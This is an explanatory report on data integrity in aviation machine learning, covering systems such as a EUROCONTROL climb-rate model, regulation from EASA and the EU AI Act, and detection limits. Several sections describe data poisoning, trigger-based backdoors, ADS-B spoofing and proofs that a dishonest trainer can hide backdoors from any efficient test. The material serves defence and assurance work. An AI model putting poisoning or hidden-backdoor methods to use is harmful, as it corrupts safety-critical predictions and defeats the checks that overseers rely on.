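# Data integrity in aviation AI: detecting compromised data and deciding when to stop relying on a model

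## How aviation AI uses data, and how the data go wrong

Most artificial intelligence in aviation is machine learning, in which a program, called a model, works out a rule from recorded examples instead of following one that an engineer wrote. These examples are the training data. In service, the model applies its rule to live inputs, called operational data. People can falsify either kind of data, equipment can corrupt it, and it can go out of date.

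Data have integrity if their source recorded the truth and the record has not been altered since. These two conditions need different checks. A digital signature can show that nobody changed an altitude report between the aircraft and the ground, but it cannot show that the altimeter was right.

### Training, testing and use

A developer trains a model on examples, each consisting of inputs and the correct answer, called the label. For a model that predicts how fast an aircraft will climb, the inputs might be the aircraft type, the airline and the departure airport, and the label is the aircraft's actual climb rate. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this across millions of examples. The developer then tests the model on examples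 held back from training. If the score is good enough, the developer freezes the weights and installs the model, which from then on receives live inputs without labels.

Deleting bad records from the training archive after a model has trained on them does not change the model's weights. The developer has to retrain on clean data or roll back to an earlier version, which helps only if that version predates the fault. A fault in a live feed can end when technicians repair the feed, because the next prediction then uses sound inputs. However, the repair does not undo decisions people already made using the false inputs, and if the system records its live feed for later training, those inputs become part of the training data.

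Testing a model on held-back examples gives limited protection against false data, because those examples usually come from the same archive as the training data. If 2 per cent of the archive is false and the developer splits it at random, about 2 per cent of the test set is false in the same way, and a model that has learned the fault is marked correct for repeating it.

### What is in service and what is on trial

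The largest recent deployment is SMART, a traffic planning tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched in September 2026 in a limited mode around Washington. It draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. The agency extended the tool to all 22 of its air traffic control centres on 10 November, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*. Its users are the traffic managers who balance demand across the airspace, not the controllers who keep aircraft apart. The company behind SMART also makes Flyways AI, a similar tool for airline dispatchers, which Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use, according to KUNR's *Do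 AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

Models that predict the path of a single aircraft usually use radar tracks and ADS-B, the unauthenticated radio broadcast by which aircraft report their own position. AirCue, a deep-learning predictor from the US company Metron, was still under evaluation in late 2026. Military Aerospace's *Brightline and Metron to integrate AI-based air traffic prediction technology* reports a fourfold gain in accuracy at three minutes ahead, a figure Metron measured itself. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates traffic flow across Europe, offers airports a service called COAST. According to EUROCONTROL's slides *AI for the European Aviation Network*, COAST uses each airport's weather and flight history to build models for spacing aircraft on final approach.

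Camera-based landing guidance is trained on images in which someone has marked the runway's position. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes one such trial system, developed with the company Daedalean, among the demonstration cases in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

Predictive maintenance uses engine sensors and maintenance records to estimate when a part will fail. Widebody jets already stream engine-health readings to the ground in real time, according to Military Aerospace's *Cybersecurity challenges grow across connected aircraft and satellite networks*. It is harder to tell from public documents how much of the analysis on the ground uses learned models and how much uses fixed thresholds that engineers chose.

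### Five kinds of data fault

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies poisoning attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse in general, a targeted attack makes it wrong on chosen cases, and a backdoor makes it wrong only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An insider who edited archived flights so that a model overestimated the climb of one aircraft type out of one airport would be carrying out a targeted attack. If the insider falsified climb rates only for flights with a single registration mark, that mark would be the trigger, and predictions for every other aircraft could stay normal.

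An attacker can tamper with a model's training without breaking into the developer's own computers. Cinà and colleagues describe developers who collect examples from outside repositories, build on a model that somebody else trained, or hand all of the training to a contractor. A landing-guidance system built on a downloaded image-recognition network inherits whatever the network's makers put into it.

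An attacker can falsify a live signal without access to the model. ADS-B carries no proof of who sent a message, so an attacker with a software-defined radio, which is cheap and widely sold, can broadcast messages from a nonexistent aircraft or alter the reported position of a real one. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) notes that an attacker can also delete messages, but that deletion alone leaves an obvious gap in the track. Imitated satellite-navigation signals can also corrupt ADS-B data by causing an aircraft's receiver to calculate a false position, which the aircraft then broadcasts.

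Accidental corruption looks much the same in a file and involves no intent. When EUROCONTROL's developers calculated climb rates from three years of position reports, some came out physically implausible, probably because of inaccurate radar plots. They deleted about 0.1 per cent of 400 million samples. (EASA's text gives the cut-off as 1 000 ft/min, which can hardly be right, since airliners routinely climb at twice that. A zero has probably gone missing.)

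Labels can be wrong even when the inputs are accurate. For example, if a mechanic replaces a healthy pump as a precaution and a clerk records the job as a pump failure, a maintenance model trained on that record learns that a healthy pump's sensor readings predict a breakdown.

Drift occurs when operational data change over time, without an attack or equipment fault, and the training data become less representative. For example, EUROCONTROL's archive of flights ran from January 2018 to September 2020, so it does not include an aircraft type that entered service in 2022. Its final months cover the pandemic, when many aircraft were lighter than usual because they carried few passengers. A model trained on this archive can be wrong about today's traffic even if every record is accurate.

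### One model's data path

The climb-rate model from that project is the most fully published example of how data move through an aviation AI system. Flow managers, dispatchers and controllers use a predicted trajectory for each flight, in three dimensions plus time. EUROCONTROL's central system recalculates these trajectories about 300 million times a day for some 30,000 flights, and errors in the predicted climb and descent make them less accurate. The project replaced one part of the calculation with a neural network. The safety document *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) described the work as exploratory, so it is best read as a worked design rather than a system known to be in operation.

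The training data come mainly from correlated position reports, which are surveillance tracks that a computer has matched to a flight plan. EUROCONTROL receives about five million a day, or roughly 167 per flight. EASA's account mentions radar, but where a national centre also receives ADS-B broadcasts, they become part of the track too. Researchers have trained similar models on ADS-B alone. The developers also collected weather forecasts and derived wind features from them, but the final ten inputs include no weather data. The inputs are the airline, the day of the year, the coordinates of both airports, the registration, the aircraft type, the planned climb rate and a band of altitude.

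Nobody writes the labels by hand. A script computes them from the position reports, interpolating where a flight has no report at the level in question. If *T* is the time at flight level *F*, then

$$T = T_{prev} + \frac{F - F_{prev}}{F_{next} - F_{prev}}\,(T_{next} - T_{prev})$$

where *prev* and *next* are the reports on either side. Take an aircraft at 10,000 ft at noon and 12,000 ft a minute later. The script puts it at 11,000 ft at thirty seconds past noon and records a climb of 2,000 ft/min. If the second report wrongly reads 13,000 ft, the label becomes 3,000 ft/min, although no one has touched a label. A false position report is therefore also a false answer.

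The developers smoothed the rates with a moving average over five values, which handles such accidental errors well. One altitude that is too high makes one rate too high and the next too low, and the two errors cancel in most of the averages. Smoothing does not remove a falsification that adds 300 ft/min to every rate. A filter for impossible values also misses it, because 2,300 ft/min is an ordinary rate of climb.

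The training method has a similar weakness. It minimises the mean absolute error, which pulls predictions towards the median label among similar flights, so scattered extreme values have little effect on the model. But a few thousand false labels for one aircraft type at one airport may outnumber the correct labels for those flights, and would then pull the predictions towards the false values.

| Stage | Who holds it | What can go wrong or be altered |
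|---|---|---|
| The aircraft measures and transmits its altitude and position | Airline, equipment maker | Sensor faults, a deceived navigation receiver |
| Ground stations receive the signals, and a computer matches them to flight plans | National air traffic provider | Injected or missing messages, a track matched to the wrong flight |
| The central system stores the reports | EUROCONTROL, as data supplier | Edited, lost or badly converted records |
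| Scripts clean the data and compute labels | EUROCONTROL, as developer | Wrong labels, a filter that removes sound data |
| The training program sets the weights | Developer and its cloud supplier | Poisoned examples, altered code or weights |
| Staff transfer the model and its lookup tables to the live system | Developer and operator | A substituted file, an altered table |
| The live system sends the details of a flight to the model | Airline, which files the plan, and operator | Wrong or outdated flight details, an unfamiliar aircraft type |
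| The trajectory reaches controllers, dispatchers and flow managers | Operator and users | A wrong prediction that looks normal |

The transfer stage is easy to overlook. The model needs the averages and standard deviations that scale its inputs, and the tables that convert categories such as aircraft types into numbers. A change to any of these can shift every prediction, even if the training data and weights are unchanged. The software can also replace an invalid input with an acceptable one, which keeps the service running but may hide a broken data feed.

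Because the model predicts climb rate from flight-plan details, a spoofed position does not directly change its prediction for that flight. But the false report can trigger a recalculation of the trajectory, and it enters the archive, which a developer may later use to train the model's replacement.

In its security assessment, as EASA summarises it, EUROCONTROL treated poisoning as mitigated because the training system was isolated and all its data came from a controlled source. It judged backdoors irrelevant to how the system operates and left the transfer to live operation out of scope. Isolation protects the archive from intruders, but not from reports that were already false when they arrived. The safety assessment also relied on the assumption that the model could not give incorrect rates for one flight after another, because testing would have revealed the design fault. That assumption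 would fail if poisoned data had spread into the test set.

### What it can mean to stop relying on a model

The mildest step is to ignore one source, for example by dropping ADS-B from a track and keeping radar. The live software can also reject a single prediction. The EUROCONTROL design requires checks on the model's output and a fallback to the older calculation, which uses a table of aircraft performance called BADA. An operator can use that fallback for every flight or roll back to an earlier model. The software lets two installed models swap names, so rolling back can be quick. The stronger steps are to retrain the model or withdraw it permanently.

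Switching this model off and returning to the existing calculation would lose little. When the developers replayed three days of 2020 traffic, the neural network improved on that calculation by between 4.6 and 6.1 per cent on average. Most organisations will find the decision harder once they have relied on a model to cut staff or reduce the spacing between aircraft.

No single party can take all of these steps. A data supplier can correct or cut off a feed, only the developer can retrain the model, and the operator controls the fallback. A regulator normally holds none of the data, but it can restrict or withdraw an approval. EUROCONTROL trains the COAST models, but the air traffic provider that deploys them is responsible for obtaining approval and is answerable for them in service.

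### Has anyone poisoned an aviation AI system?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of data poisoning in an aviation AI system in service. Searches of news coverage and research preprints returned warnings and experiments, but they would miss a case recorded only in an incident database or one that an airline has not disclosed.

In February 2024, a committee of US manufacturers in the Aerospace Industries Association wrote in *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* that current guidance gave no protection against data poisoning. It cited other industries as proof that the danger was real. The real cases in the survey by Cinà and colleagues are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive language from its users, and extremists who mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI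 Against Data Manipulation* cites laboratory attacks on language models and a Russian propaganda network. None of these examples involves an aircraft. Eliran Almong, who runs the aviation security company Cyviation and has a commercial interest in stressing the threat, says in Help Net Security's *Aviation cyber risk sits on the ground* (2026) that no airline has yet suffered a material cyber loss through an aircraft.

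In November 2026, a nationwide ground stop came three days after the expansion of SMART, an AI system. SMART came under suspicion, though not over poisoned data. The FAA and the company that built the tool denied any connection, and the transportation secretary blamed a wiring project that had overloaded the network.

The evidence on poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers planted the bad examples themselves. These experiments can measure how often a detector finds a given attack, but not how often an airline will encounter one, and without that figure nobody can work out what share of a detector's alarms would be real. For false satellite-navigation signals and corrupted operational data, pilots have filed reports and investigators have reconstructed failures. The lack of such records for poisoning does not prove that it has never happened, because a targeted attack can leave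 a model's overall test score almost unchanged, and to its users the model would seem only occasionally wrong.

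## What regulators and standards require of the data

European aviation law contains general duties on information security, but detailed requirements for training data exist only in guidance and proposals. The fullest guidance is EASA's Concept Paper (Issue 02, March 2024). It lists numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval for a system. For many of these, EASA gives an "anticipated means of compliance", its early view of what would satisfy the objective.

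EASA calls the paper a first set of objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. However, the agency can cite the paper in a Certification Review Item, which it uses to settle the requirements for a particular certification project. A manufacturer therefore takes a risk by ignoring the paper.

### Duties that attach to the data sets

Before anyone collects data, the applicant must write data quality requirements (DQRs) under Objective DA-04 for each parameter in the model's operational design domain, the declared range of conditions in which the model should work. The DQRs specify how accurate and fine-grained the data must be, how good the labels must be, and whether staff must be able to trace each value to its origin. They also cover whether the data suit the period of intended use, how fully the data must represent the model's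 operating conditions, and how separate the training and test sets must be. For EUROCONTROL's climb-rate model, one requirement might be that every altitude is correct to within 100 ft.

The list also includes integrity, which EASA defines narrowly as assurance that the data have not been corrupted in storage, processing or transmission. It treats values that were wrong at the source as a matter of accuracy.

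Objective DM-01 then requires the applicant to identify its data sources and collect data that meet the DQRs. These sources may be internal, public or contracted. For outside data, EASA lets the applicant treat a later point in the chain as the origin if it explains how others managed the data up to that point. For example, EUROCONTROL could begin its provenance record (where data came from and who changed them) at the position reports it receives from national providers, which is practical because it does not run their radars. But a spoofed position enters earlier in the chain, where the applicant can explain how others managed the data but has no records of its own.

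Under Objective DM-07, the applicant verifies the data throughout the process, and not just once at the end. EASA suggests five kinds of check.

To check completeness, the applicant can divide the range of each input into bands and count the records in each combination of bands, or cell. The climb-rate model has ten inputs, so ten bands for each would give ten billion cells. EUROCONTROL's 400 million samples could fill at most 4 per cent of them. Most of the empty cells would be harmless, because no airline flies those combinations of aircraft, route and altitude. The count does not show which empty cells next year's flights will fall into, so someone who knows the traffic has to identify them.

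The applicant can check representativeness with standard statistical tests that compare the distribution of a value such as altitude in the data with its expected distribution in service. EASA warns that these tests may not be enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

The check for correctness covers errors already in the source, sensor bias, reliance on a single source and wrong labels. It also covers mistakes by the people or tools that clean the data, including the removal of genuine outliers.

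Traceability means being able to follow each data set unambiguously back to its source and reproduce every operation performed on it along the way. After an incident, a developer who can trace 5,000 bad records to one faulty receiver can remove them and retrain the model.

To be independent, a safety-related model's test set must share no data points with the training set or with the validation set, which developers use to compare versions of a model during training. EASA would tolerate some overlap for less critical uses. A test set can meet the no-overlap requirement and still come from the same falsified archive as the training set.

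In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested how workable some of these checks are. They reviewed more than 80 references on completeness and representativeness, then tried the most promising methods on aviation data, including photographs of aircraft damage and tables from a collision-avoidance system for drones. The methods gave some information about tables and images, but experiments on speech data produced nothing helpful. No method was sufficient alone, and all needed careful expert analysis. These experiments looked for gaps in data sets. Deliberate falsification should be harder to find, because the attacker can choose values that look ordinary.

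### Duties that attach to attacks

Under Objective IS-01, the applicant identifies which information-security risks to the system and its data sets could affect safety. EASA describes two attacks to consider besides poisoning. In an evasion attack, someone searches for a small change to a live input that produces a large change in the output. In an oracle attack, someone sends the model crafted inputs and studies its outputs, either to copy the model or to prepare a poisoning or evasion attack.

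A fake ADS-B broadcast of a nonexistent aircraft does not fit any of these categories well. The attacker has not altered training data or searched for a tiny input change that confuses the network, and the model may process the false position exactly as its developers intended. The applicant would have to identify this case in the ordinary security risk assessment, which EASA expects for AI systems as it does for other systems.

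Under Objective IS-02, the applicant documents how it will address each risk. EASA refers applicants to a list of controls that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published in 2021. Under Objective IS-03, the applicant then verifies that its controls work, for example by applying STRIP, a published test for backdoors, before the model enters service.

The Concept Paper also covers poisoning under the duties of the organisation as a whole. Under Provision ORG-02 (section C.6.1), the organisation should continuously assess security risks in design, production and operation. EASA's draft means of compliance mentions unauthorised changes to the training, validation and test sets, as well as inputs designed to slow a model until it stops responding. Because an organisation "should" assess its risks and "could" consider poisoning among them, a company that left poisoning out would have to defend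 the omission but would not have broken an explicit instruction.

An applicant can meet IS-03 by showing that its controls stop the attacks it tried, but it cannot test them against methods that have not yet been invented. EASA says that no commonly recognised protection measure has been "proved to be effective in all cases", because the security of machine learning is still under study. It expects the protection of an AI system to degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology, so it wants systems that fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

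A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks a model during operation and can switch to a conventional backup. EASA accepts a monitor as compensation when an applicant cannot fully explain a model or assure its training, but not when the security assessment has gaps.

The agency also limits the harm that compromised data could cause. For now, it will not accept machine learning in aircraft items at development assurance levels A and B, the two highest, which apply where a failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. It also does not accept systems that continue to learn in service, which removes one way to poison a model.

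### Which European rules bind

The binding rules most relevant to data poisoning are in Part-IS, the information-security rules in Regulations 2022/1645 and 2023/203. The first regulation covers design and production organisations, among others, and the second covers airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic providers. Each organisation must run an information security management system to identify and treat risks to aviation safety and to prepare to detect and handle incidents. JD Supra's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* stresses that managers are directly accountable for this, and adds that organisations covered by NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, must comply with both NIS 2 and Part-IS.

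According to EASA, organisations that use machine learning will have to manage threats such as data poisoning during development to comply with Part-IS. The law therefore already covers a poisoned training set, through the general duty to manage security risks. It is less clear whether it covers drift or accidental labelling errors, since neither is a security threat in the usual sense. The general duty also doesn't specify which tests a company should run on a data set. EASA publishes guidance on how to apply Part-IS, but according to its *Management of information security risks*, guidance material is non-binding.

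Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 10 covers the quality and governance of training data, and Article 15 covers cybersecurity, including protection against data poisoning. For aviation products that fall under Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's main aviation safety law, these requirements bind manufacturers only indirectly. Article 108 amends the aviation law so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. Until those rules exist, manufacturers have no finished aviation rules on how Article 10 applies to their training data.

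EASA began to fill this gap with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, according to its full title as given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, designed so that aviation domains outside Article 108 can use it later. EASA's slides on the proposal show the Act's data duties, including the examination of data for bias, next to the matching objectives of the Concept Paper.

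The proposal is generic. A second, which EASA planned for 2026, would incorporate the framework into the regulations for each aviation domain, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, including Part-IS and others that range from pilot licensing to ground handling.

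EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026. The list includes NPA 2025-07 and a new draft of the Concept Paper, but no second proposal or final text. The new draft, Proposed Issue 03, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. It also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. When announcing the draft, EASA (2026) called it the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

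| Text | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part-IS, Regulation 2022/1645 | Binding | Applies since 16 October 2025 |
| Part-IS, Regulation 2023/203 | Binding | Applies since 22 February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 108 | Binding on those who write aviation rules | The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance | Published in March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Published on 10 November 2025 for three months of consultation |
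| Second NPA | None yet | Planned for 2026, absent from EASA's list of September 2026 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Published on 3 June 2026, comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

### Older standards and parallel work

Aviation had rules for data long before it used machine learning. DO-200B, which the European standards body EUROCAE publishes as ED-76A, governs how companies process aeronautical data such as aircraft navigation databases. US and European regulators still accept it as a way to show that a supplier handled its data properly.

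Suppose a national authority publishes the coordinates of a runway threshold. A database company converts them and passes them on, and at each step it can compare the result with what it received. The comparison will reveal a changed digit but not an error in the original survey, which has to be found by some other means, such as a new survey. In either case, each entry has one correct value, which someone can check at the site.

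EASA based its data quality requirements (DQRs) on those in ED-76A and adapted them to machine learning, for example to cover the quality of labels, which has no obvious counterpart in a navigation database. The adaptation is harder than the shared vocabulary suggests, because nobody can measure a past flight's climb again to check the data, as they could re-survey a runway.

EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE have also worked on a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. It was still in preparation when EASA published Issue 02, and the agency expected to refine its own means of compliance as the standard progressed. EASA's September 2026 paper does not mention a finished edition, but it mainly lists EASA's own work, so the omission is only weak evidence that the standard was still unfinished.

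In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, which sets out planned work and imposes no duties on manufacturers. The FAA intends to build on existing aviation approval processes and industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. EASA makes the same distinction and does not currently accept learning AI.

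A draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, may eventually help determine what counts as adequate protection. It is meant to supply objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves a given security goal, and it covers data poisoning. Its listed publication date is 12 January 2027. The standard is not specific to aviation, so EASA or an applicant would still have to show that its criteria suit a flight model.

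### Advice from the security agencies

The most concrete instructions come from outside aviation, in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document is advice for any organisation that uses AI, including operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies recommend that developers digitally sign the original data, that everyone who changes the data sign the revision, and that each change be recorded in a log that nobody can overwrite. Hashes, short codes computed from a file, then reveal later alterations. Staff should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the training before the bad data produce a model, and audit the whole database.

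The agencies suggest that buyers of outside data require the supplier to certify formally that it knows of no compromised data in the set. This certification is only as reliable as the supplier's own checks. Public image collections are a particular problem because many are lists of web links. An attacker can buy expired domains that the links point to and replace the pictures, in some cases for as little as $60. The risk extends to landing guidance built on a downloaded network.

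The guidance is weaker on how to tell an attack from drift. The NSA and its partners suggest that gradual change points to drift, while abrupt and dramatic change points to an attacker. The speed of a change is a good reason to investigate, but it is poor evidence of intent. One of their own examples of drift is a supplier that switches a field from miles to kilometres, which can happen overnight, and a patient attacker could raise false climb rates by a few feet per minute each week.

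### Can existing assurance be adapted?

There is a good case that existing aviation processes can be extended to cover AI data. Aviation companies already define the quality of their data, control versions of their software, assess security threats and report unsafe conditions, and Part-IS applies whatever technology they use. EASA already extends AMC 20-42, its guidance on the airworthiness security of ordinary systems, to airborne machine learning, with allowances for how the technology differs. Extending familiar processes is also practical because aviation already has the inspectors and engineers to carry them out.

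Engineers show that conventional software is safe by breaking a requirement for the whole system into smaller ones until each corresponds to particular pieces of code, then testing each piece. In a trained network, no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "do not overestimate the climb of this aircraft type". EASA acknowledges that this flow-down of requirements may not fully describe a data-driven system, whose performance depends heavily on its training and operational data. A reviewer can therefore read every line of the training program without finding a fault caused by the data.

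Statistical theory can put an upper bound on how much a model's error in service will exceed its error in development, but for large neural networks the bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA acknowledges this, and one reason it gives for refusing machine learning at the highest criticality levels is that some of the harder objectives lack a means of compliance.

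Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the regulatory affairs team at CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, describes NPA 2025-07 as a completely new framework that does not amend existing sector rules. That is accurate for the first proposal, but the terms of reference list many regulations, which shows that EASA intends to attach the framework to existing law.

The procedures for controlling data seem to transfer well, since signing files, recording sources and restricting access work the same way for a training archive as for a navigation database. Acceptance is harder to transfer because an inspector can compare a runway coordinate with a survey but has no comparable reference for an entire training set. The sceptics have the better argument on this point, and more of the same paperwork would not resolve their objection.

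An auditor can use these texts to confirm that a company wrote its DQRs, named its sources, considered poisoning and tested its controls. Objectives IS-01 to IS-03 do not set a minimum share of poisoned records that a control must find, or a maximum number of false alarms. A company could complete every step and still not know whether its checks would find 2,000 false climb rates among 400 million samples.

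## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee about detection

The regulations do not specify a miss rate, but engineers can calculate how often a check will fail to detect a change to a message or file between sender and receiver. That rate depends largely on the length of the check. Mathematical guarantees are weaker and depend on more conditions when the data were already false before they were sent.

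### Alteration in transit and storage

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) uses the remainder from a division. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by a fixed divisor that both sides know, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the results. With 97 as the divisor, an altitude of 11,000 ft leaves a remainder of 39. If noise turns the altitude into 13,000 ft, the remainder becomes 2 and the receiver rejects the message. (Real CRCs use a binary form of division, but the principle is the same.)

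If corruption turns a message into essentially random bits, the message has a 2<sup>−*k*</sup> probability of passing a check of *k* bits by chance. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a study for the FAA by Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), gives this probability as about one in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. If noise scrambled every one of the five million position reports that EUROCONTROL receives each day, one would pass a 32-bit check about every two years and four months.

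Cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs) are guaranteed to detect small errors. For example, the 32-bit CRC used in Ethernet detects every error of up to three bits in messages up to 91,607 bits long. These figures assume that bits flip randomly and independently, which describes electrical noise fairly well.

A cyclic redundancy check does not protect against forgery. Someone who wants to change 11,000 ft to 13,000 ft can edit the number, calculate the new remainder and attach it. The divisor is public and the calculation involves no secret, so the forged message always passes the check.

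A cryptographic hash is much harder to get around, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If a developer hashes the training archive and keeps the hash where an attacker cannot reach it, any later edit will show. If the hash is stored with the archive, the attacker can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The supplier creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but an attacker without the private key cannot sign an edited file. The guarantee holds as long as the private key stays secret and the underlying mathematical problem stays hard.

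All three checks detect only changes made after data are recorded, so they pass data that were false from the start. If a faulty altimeter reads 13,000 ft at 11,000 ft, the aircraft's equipment computes a valid CRC for 13,000 ft. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) acknowledges that signed provenance metadata alone cannot show whether content is "true". An investigator can still use a signature to identify whose key signed the false record.

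### Limiting what false samples can do

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how much damage a given number of false training samples can do, rather than detecting them.

One method splits the training data into groups, assigning each sample by a rule that depends only on that sample, and trains a separate model on each group. The models then vote on each prediction. Since each sample belongs to one group, inserting or deleting a sample can change at most one model and therefore one vote.

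Suppose 50 models vote on whether a flight will climb faster than 2,000 ft/min, and the result is 40 to 10 in favour of "yes". An attacker who inserts one sample can at worst turn one "yes" into a "no", which cuts the lead of 30 by two. After 14 such changes the vote is 26 to 24, and "yes" still wins. After 15 it is 25 to 25. Levine and Feizi number the possible answers and give a tie to the lower number, so the result is safe against 15 changes if "yes" has the lower number and against 14 if it does not. In general, the number of changes that cannot alter the result is at least

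$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of votes for the winner and *n<sub>c′</sub>* the number for a rival. The last term adds one if the rival would win a tie, and the brackets mean rounding down. Editing an existing sample counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version and inserts a new one, perhaps in another group. The 40-to-10 vote is therefore safe against seven edited samples under either tie rule.

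This guarantee, called a certificate, shows that inserting or deleting up to 14 samples could not have changed this particular prediction. The prediction may still be wrong for other reasons. The certificate does not detect compromised data or show how many false samples the archive contains.

Voting reduces accuracy because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, 50 models voting together were right 70.16 per cent of the time, while ordinary networks trained on the whole set commonly exceed 90 per cent. For half of the test images, the vote was both correct and safe against nine changes to the training set. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65 per cent and the protection fell to five changes. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, and 1,200 models voting on them reached 95.85 per cent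 accuracy, with half of the test images safe against 448 changes to a training set of 60,000.

For EUROCONTROL's climb-rate archive, protection against 2,000 edited samples means protection against 4,000 changes. The lead in a vote cannot exceed the number of models voting, so this would take at least 8,000 models that all agree, each trained on about 50,000 of the 400 million samples. The developer would also have to sort climb rates into bands, because the method chooses among categories. The models seem very unlikely to all agree on a flight whose climb rate is near the edge of a band.

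The guarantee is stronger if an attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn from all the inputs, and each changed label can affect only one model. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi obtained 89.02 per cent accuracy with 1,000 models, and half of the test images were safe against 392 label changes. This assumption would roughly fit an attacker who can fake position reports but cannot alter flight plans, because the climb-rate model takes its labels from position reports and most of its inputs from flight plans.

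However, the climb-rate data break another assumption, that changing one item affects only one group. EUROCONTROL smooths each rate over five values, so one false position report affects several labels, and the splitting rule may put those labels in different groups. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to samples that depend on one another, but still requires this assumption. A developer could try to satisfy it by keeping all the samples from a flight in the same group.

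The averages and standard deviations used to scale a model's inputs cause the same problem. If a script computes them from the whole archive, every model depends on every sample and the proof fails. Levine and Feizi found this mistake in published code they had adopted, and recalculated the values separately for each group. They also had to sort the samples and set fixed random seeds so that the same data always produced the same model.

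*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves some of the earlier bounds, giving stronger guarantees against changed labels with notably fewer groups, though only for sufficiently wide networks. There may be little more to gain against poisoning in general. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, Levine and Feizi's method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few examples as the task allows.

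### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. Their theorem is often relevant to a company that buys a model, but it does not cover an attacker who can only falsify data.

Their first construction works on any model. The trainer adds a component that checks for a valid digital signature hidden in the fine detail of an input, such as the last digits of its numbers, and changes the output when it finds one. A tester who can only feed in inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find a single case where the model misbehaves. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most of modern computing also relies on. An inspector who can read the model's code might still notice the extra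 component.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data, but plants a secret pattern in the supposedly random numbers that start the process. To recognise the pattern, the inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For a model built on random Fourier features, that problem is continuous learning with errors, and for a simple network with one hidden layer, it is sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

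These networks are small and unusual. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly.

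Bogdanov and colleagues extended the result to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer can then add a secret pattern to any input and get almost the same output, so a landing camera's network might produce nearly identical outputs for two very different pictures. If the first layer compresses the input enough, the honest and backdoored models are statistically so close that no test could reliably distinguish them, even with unlimited computing power. This proof does not apply to most image networks, because they adjust their first layer during training.

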